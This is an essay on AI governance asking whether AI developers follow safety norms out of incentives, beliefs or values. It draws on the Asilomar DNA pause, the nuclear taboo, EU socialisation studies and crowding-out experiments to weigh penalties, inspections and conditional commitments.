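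In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on how risky each experiment seemed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

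Belief in the danger clearly mattered. In the early 1970s, well before anyone proposed a general pause, Berg put off one of his experiments after colleagues warned him about it. Fear of outside control mattered too. Lawyers at Asilomar told the scientists that they could be liable if somebody got hurt, and many participants expected politicians to step in if they failed to agree. The effect of professional duty is harder to isolate, because a biologist who broke the pause would also have had trouble publishing the results. The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and nobody had to give up a product launch.

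By the late 1970s, experts had concluded that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and experiments with a mouse virus supported this conclusion. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines from 1979. By then James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, had become a fierce critic of the restrictions. These events are easier to explain if scientists had followed the rules because they believed in the danger than if they had valued the rules themselves.

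But the new risk estimates were convenient for the biologists. The historian Susan Wright has argued that their wish to avoid legislation influenced how they assessed and presented the evidence. They still seem to have been broadly right about the risk, since decades of such experiments have caused no known epidemic.

An episode from 1977 looks more like the AI race. A group at the University of California, San Francisco was competing with a group at Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The San Francisco researchers used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They took the rule seriously enough to destroy the material and repeat the work with an approved carrier, but they did not tell the public, which learned of the violation months later when the journal *Science* reported it.

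Berg himself doubted that the pause would be easy to repeat. In 2008, he pointed out that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists by then worked for companies. Nearly everyone who trains the most capable AI models also works for a company.

### Would people use a nuclear weapon if it worked better?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in 1991 against Iraq, which had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using them had developed, and that American leaders gradually came to think a civilised country does not use such weapons.

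Tannenwald's historical evidence includes leaders who felt constrained by the norm against using nuclear weapons without accepting it. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, talked about having to break down the taboo. For them it was a political penalty on using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks later leaders took the taboo much more for granted. But those leaders seldom faced situations where a nuclear weapon would have been far more useful than the alternatives, so their restraint does not show how strong the norm was.

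Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by varying how useful nuclear weapons would be. They asked Americans to read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. Some readers learned that each attack had a 90 percent chance of success, while others learned that the conventional attack had only a 45 percent chance.

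When the two options were equally effective, only about one in five people preferred the nuclear attack. When the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Most people thus had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but for many of them it mattered less than a 45-point better chance of destroying the laboratory. Even those who still refused had not necessarily internalised a taboo, because the main reason they gave was a belief about consequences. They thought an attack would set a precedent and make other countries more likely to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

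Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their survey's scenario, the United States could end a war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians, or it could invade and lose 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent of the Americans surveyed said they would approve of the bombing. Approval was about the same when expected civilian deaths were 2 million.

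These surveys measure the views of people who will never have to make the decision. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied people closer to that decision, using records of Cold War exercises in which American officials and officers acted out crises. The players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys might suggest. They may have had moral objections or a better idea of what could go wrong afterwards.

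The experiments suggest that we shouldn't expect too much from AI safety norms. The nuclear norm is more than seventy years old, and pictures of Hiroshima have been widely seen. If half of the public would set that norm aside for a large enough military advantage, a norm from 2023 may not survive a large commercial one. But Pauly's findings suggest that the people in charge can be more careful than the public. Researchers could test this for AI by giving similar scenarios to developers' staff and leaders and varying how much revenue a delay would cost.

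### Did working in Brussels change people?

European institutions are a good place to look for changed preferences because officials from many countries work together there for years. Several of the studies Checkel collected in 2005 measured whether working together changed how these officials thought.

Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior officials of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, in 1996 and 2002. They worked there full time and had promised to serve Europe rather than their own governments, so they should have been easy to socialise. Many supported giving Europe more authority, but Hooghe traced this mostly to their experiences at home and much less to their years at the Commission. Jan Beyers studied national officials who attended meetings of the Council, where member governments negotiate. More contact with European colleagues did not reliably make them see themselves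 as representatives of Europe, and their domestic background again mattered considerably.

Jeffrey Lewis found more change among the ambassadors who prepare the Council's decisions. They met every week and developed a strong habit of helping each other reach agreement, sometimes by arguing with their own governments. But they took on this role in addition to their old one, and still defended their countries' interests.

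The clearest case of persuasion came from outside the European Union. Alexandra Gheciu studied how NATO taught Czech and Romanian officials about democratic control of the military after the Cold War, and concluded that some of them changed their minds about what was right. They saw themselves as newcomers and NATO as a legitimate teacher, which fits Checkel's finding that persuasion worked better on inexperienced officials in Ukraine than on officials in Germany.

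If AI companies resemble the Commission, their employees' concern for safety will mostly reflect whom they hired. The leaders of rival developers are even less likely to change one another, since they meet far less often than the ambassadors did and have more to hide. Young researchers in their first job are probably the most open to persuasion, as the Czech and Romanian officials were. But the same colleague may teach them both why a model must pass its safety tests and why it has to launch before a rival's.

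## What difference does the answer make to how safety norms are supported?

A government or foundation that wants AI developers to finish their safety tests could hire inspectors, fund research into how dangerous the models are, or try to influence who runs the companies and what those people care about. The best choice depends on why developers follow the norm when they do.

| If the norm works mainly through | Support it with | What changes in the release decision |
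|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Monitoring, penalties, agreements that bind rivals together | The chance and cost of getting caught, and what a developer loses by waiting |
| Beliefs | Shared evaluations, incident reports, credible evidence about rivals' conduct | The developer's estimate of the danger and of what its rivals will do |
| Wants | Professional training, protection for staff who object, a purpose written into the company's structure | How much the developer minds harming others or breaking the rule |

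In 2019, Askell and colleagues proposed strategies that mostly concern incentives and beliefs: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also pointed out that developers can agree to invest in safety and still compete in research. That matters because competition law forbids companies from colluding against their customers, and an agreement to slow down could look like collusion.

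Some measures make sense on any of the three accounts. In the earlier model, a developer could gain $100 million by breaking a safety rule. It expected to lose $40 million through penalties and $50 million through a catastrophe, so it broke the rule. Suppose a new law protecting employees who report breaches raises the chance of detection from 40 to 60 percent. The expected penalty rises to $60 million and the total expected loss to $110 million, so the developer follows the rule even though it cares no more about safety than before. The same protection helps a researcher bring bad news to the company's leaders, and it may keep people who value the rule from resigning.

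Williams and Freund describe some protections of this kind in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Staff can flag possible violations anonymously, and most can read the unredacted risk reports. An outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund would also have liked it to promise a minimum level of staffing or spending on safety, which would be easier to check than a statement of purpose.

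### Choosing the wrong remedy

Suppose lawmakers raise the penalty in the model from 100 to 150. The developer now expects to lose 110 by breaking the rule, so it complies for years. The lawmakers conclude that testing has become part of the company's culture and repeal the penalty. The developer then expects to lose only 50, from a possible catastrophe, so it skips the tests. Even if it had partly internalised the norm and put a weight of 20 on the rule, it would skip them, because 70 is less than the 100 it gains by doing so. Repeal would be safe only if that weight had grown to more than 50, and nobody could have learned that from the developer's compliance under the penalty.

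More evidence can be just as useless for a developer that already believes in the danger but cannot stop alone. In the earlier race between five companies, the chance of a catastrophe was 25 percent, and each company expected to end up 10 worse off than if nobody raced. Suppose a convincing study raises the estimate to 35 percent. Each company now expects −22 from racing (0.65 × 0.2 × 100 − 35). If one company withdraws and the chance falls only to 32 percent, that company expects −32. So all five keep racing, even though they now have a better estimate of the danger.

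The study has some value, because each company would now gain 22 instead of 10 from an agreement that stopped everyone, but somebody has to offer them that agreement. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because it would fall behind while others continued, so a campaign to persuade Anthropic that AI is dangerous would probably achieve very little.

Trusting a developer's mission can also be a mistake. Suppose a developer puts a weight of 20 on the rule. With the original penalty, its total is 110, more than the 100 it would gain by breaking the rule, so it complies. If a regulator trusts its mission and inspects it less, cutting the chance of detection from 40 to 10 percent, the total drops to 80 and the developer breaks the rule. Competition could have the same effect by raising the gain to 130, and so could new owners who don't share the founders' concern.

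If a penalty doesn't change developers' motives, threatening every developer with one might be the safest approach, since at worst it would be unnecessary for some of them.

### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence that it may not is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least 10 minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about $380. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

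These averages, worked out from the published figures, give the number of late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled once parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high when they no longer did. (The further rise after the fine ended was not statistically significant.)

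The data fit two explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fine changed what parents wanted or only what they believed. Many people take the result as proof that a fine can destroy a moral motive. Parents may have thought of the teacher as doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse, and then come to see her extra time as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were late too often, and they may have feared that the owner would expel their child. When she introduced a small fine, they inferred that she would do nothing worse, and cancelling the fine did not make her seem any stricter.

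A small legal fine could affect an AI developer in either way. A developer that vaguely expected an accident to bring public fury and a ban might become less careful on learning that California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Relaxing completely would be a mistake, because lawsuits and new laws could still cost it far more. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made the parents pick up their children on time.

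### When incentives help and when they hurt

Incentives can weaken moral motives, which economists call crowding out, or strengthen them, which they call crowding in. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found both effects, with crowding out more common.

It identifies four ways an incentive can affect motives. People may learn something unwelcome about whoever imposed it, for example that she distrusts them. They may take the incentive as a sign that they are in a market, where self-interest is acceptable. They may resent losing control over their conduct. Long exposure to incentives may also teach them different preferences, although experiments that last a few hours are a poor way to study this.

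How an authority introduces a charge seems to matter a great deal. When Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a large publicity campaign explaining why, use of the bags fell by 94 percent in two weeks. The Haifa centres had given no reasons for their fines. In group experiments, players who contribute little often respond well to fines from other players who gain nothing by punishing them. Mild penalties also work better when the group has voted for them than when the experimenter imposes them.

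Removing a penalty can also send a message. Turnout among Swiss voters fell after the authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting, while making it easier to vote by post had no effect. Voters had apparently treated the fine as a reminder that voting was a duty. If a government repealed a small fine for skipping safety tests, developers might likewise take the repeal as a sign that testing no longer mattered.

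Later research makes crowding out look less general than the Haifa result suggests. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner did not change average compliance, because it fell among people who generally cared about others but rose enough among the more selfish to offset this. When the compensation went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others complied more, presumably because they could no longer see paying it as buying their way out.

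That result favours fines paid to the state over payments to victims, but other experiments support the opposite conclusion. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) found that people took less care to prevent accidents when they faced a fine that would fund a good cause than when they faced damages of the same amount. Perhaps they felt that the good cause made up for the harm.

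The evidence on what happens after incentives end is also mixed. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) combined data from experiments with 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources. Payments increased conservation, and on average people did not conserve less once the payments stopped. However, the payments were rewards rather than fines, and the researchers doubt how far such experiments apply elsewhere.

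Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, did find a lasting effect. Workers in their experiments cooperated less even after incentives were removed. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 20. The largest possible fine was 80, so it could enforce an effort of 12, which cost the worker 77, but not 13, which cost 84. An effort of 12 produced a joint gain of 343, while full effort would have produced 567. Without fines or bonuses, workers often did more than the minimum for a generous employer. When the contract made it profitable to provide the requested effort, they did no more than it could enforce.

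Most of the decline in cooperation came from employers, who offered lower wages after using incentives. Workers responded to a given wage about as generously as before, so their willingness to return a favour had changed little. An observer who saw only the lower effort might have concluded that the incentives had made workers more selfish.

### Do companies react like parents?

A developer with a legal department already calculates the cost of breaking rules, so it may have few moral motives that a fine could weaken. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that crowding out does least harm where such motives are already weak. If so, the risk is greatest among staff at the developers that care most about safety. A researcher who used to look for dangers nobody had asked about may stop once testing means completing the legal department's checklist. This is plausible, but no one seems to have run experiments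 on it at AI developers.

IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes crowding out as a minor concern in many settings, but notes that an incentive for one good activity can draw effort away from another. A developer fined for failing to run a biological weapons test might move staff to that test from work on risks that no law covers, even if everyone there still cared as much about safety.

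Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's findings on an American programme in which industrial plants promised to police their own pollution. On average, plants that joined had fewer abnormal toxic releases afterwards, and regulators inspected them less closely. But only plants with clean records improved, so a regulator that relaxed its inspections of plants with a history of violations because of the promise was probably making a mistake.

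Short and Toffel later found, in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (2010), that companies more often kept such promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the companies had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. That could mean that threats weaken a company's own commitment, or that companies that need threatening are less committed in the first place. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, concludes that, in practice, watching companies matters more than threatening them, and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can do some of the watching. For AI, this supports giving inspectors and outside researchers more access, even where lawmakers cannot agree on larger fines.

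Even if penalties weaken moral motives, the right response may be a larger penalty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare a policymaker to a doctor who finds that a medicine works less well than expected and can reasonably prescribe a stronger dose. If a fine cuts the weight a developer puts on the rule from 20 to zero but adds 60 to the expected penalty, the developer's overall incentive to comply still rises by 40. A token fine that removed the same 20 but added only 5 would leave the developer with less incentive to comply than no fine at all.

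### Habits and conditional promises

A policymaker who doesn't know which account is right can combine measures or introduce them in stages. If calculation can turn into rule-following, as March and Olsen suggest, the policymaker could start with penalties and let habits form. At first, a company runs safety tests to avoid penalties. It then hires testers, builds launches around their work and promotes people who are used to working this way. By then, someone would have to decide to drop the tests and defend that decision.

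It is hard to know when the habit can survive without the penalty, but there is often no need to find out. Keeping a penalty that nobody incurs takes little effort, whereas repealing it risks losing the deterrent and sending the unwelcome message that Swiss voters seem to have received. A government that does want to relax enforcement could reduce inspections for one minor rule and audit the results a year later.

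A promise to stop if rivals verifiably stop has a different advantage, because developers with a range of motives could keep it. Waiting is easier for a company when its rivals wait too, whether it wants profit or a safe outcome. A company that values keeping its word can also keep this promise more easily, because it would not have to stop alone.

Such a promise is only as reliable as the evidence about rivals. In the earlier example, a developer had an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each of five competitors, so it had a one-in-three chance of getting it for all five. If inspections raised the chance for each competitor to 98 percent, the chance for all five would rise to about 90 percent. If the promise required evidence about any four of the five, the chance of getting enough evidence would be 74 percent without better inspections, but one careless competitor could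 then go ahead unnoticed.

Inspections also require organisations that can carry them out. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established ones existed. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them, because their founders would know they had a customer.

### Why not just enforce the rules?

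A sceptic could say that attention to motives is unnecessary. A food inspector can pass a clean kitchen or close a dirty one without knowing why the owner keeps it that way. Motives are also hard to observe and easy to fake, and a chief executive who sincerely cares about safety may be gone next year. On this view, lawmakers should assume that developers want only profit and set penalties large enough to deter unsafe conduct.

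This is good advice for writing the rules, but the size of the penalty needed depends on the chance of detection. In the model, the developer gains 100 by breaking the rule and expects to lose 50 through a catastrophe, so the expected penalty has to exceed 50. If the developer also puts a weight of 20 on the rule, the expected penalty only has to exceed 30.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if it cares only about profit | Penalty needed if it puts a weight of 20 on the rule |
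|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $125 million | $75 million |
| 10 percent | $500 million | $300 million |
| 1 percent | $5 billion | $3 billion |

The sceptic is right about breaches that are easy to see, such as failing to publish a framework. But the fine needed to deter a carelessly run internal test could be larger than any court would impose. If the developer cared even modestly about the rule, the required fine would be 40 percent smaller.

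Enforcement also depends on having a rule to enforce. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, workers gave only as much effort as their contracts could secure, although more effort would have increased the two sides' combined gains. AI law is at least as incomplete as those contracts, because lawmakers cannot list dangers that nobody has discovered yet. A developer's employees are the people most likely to notice a new danger, but a company that does only what the law requires has no reason to look for one or disclose it. Kranton (2021), reviewing Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, quotes his general conclusion that "incentives cannot alone provide the foundations of good governance".

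The sceptic is largely right that lawmakers can amend an incomplete rule but have no reliable way to make a company care, and this is a good reason to start with inspections and penalties. But lawmakers usually amend a rule after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. Until the rule is amended, much depends on whether an engineer tells anyone about a strange result in a test that the law does not require.
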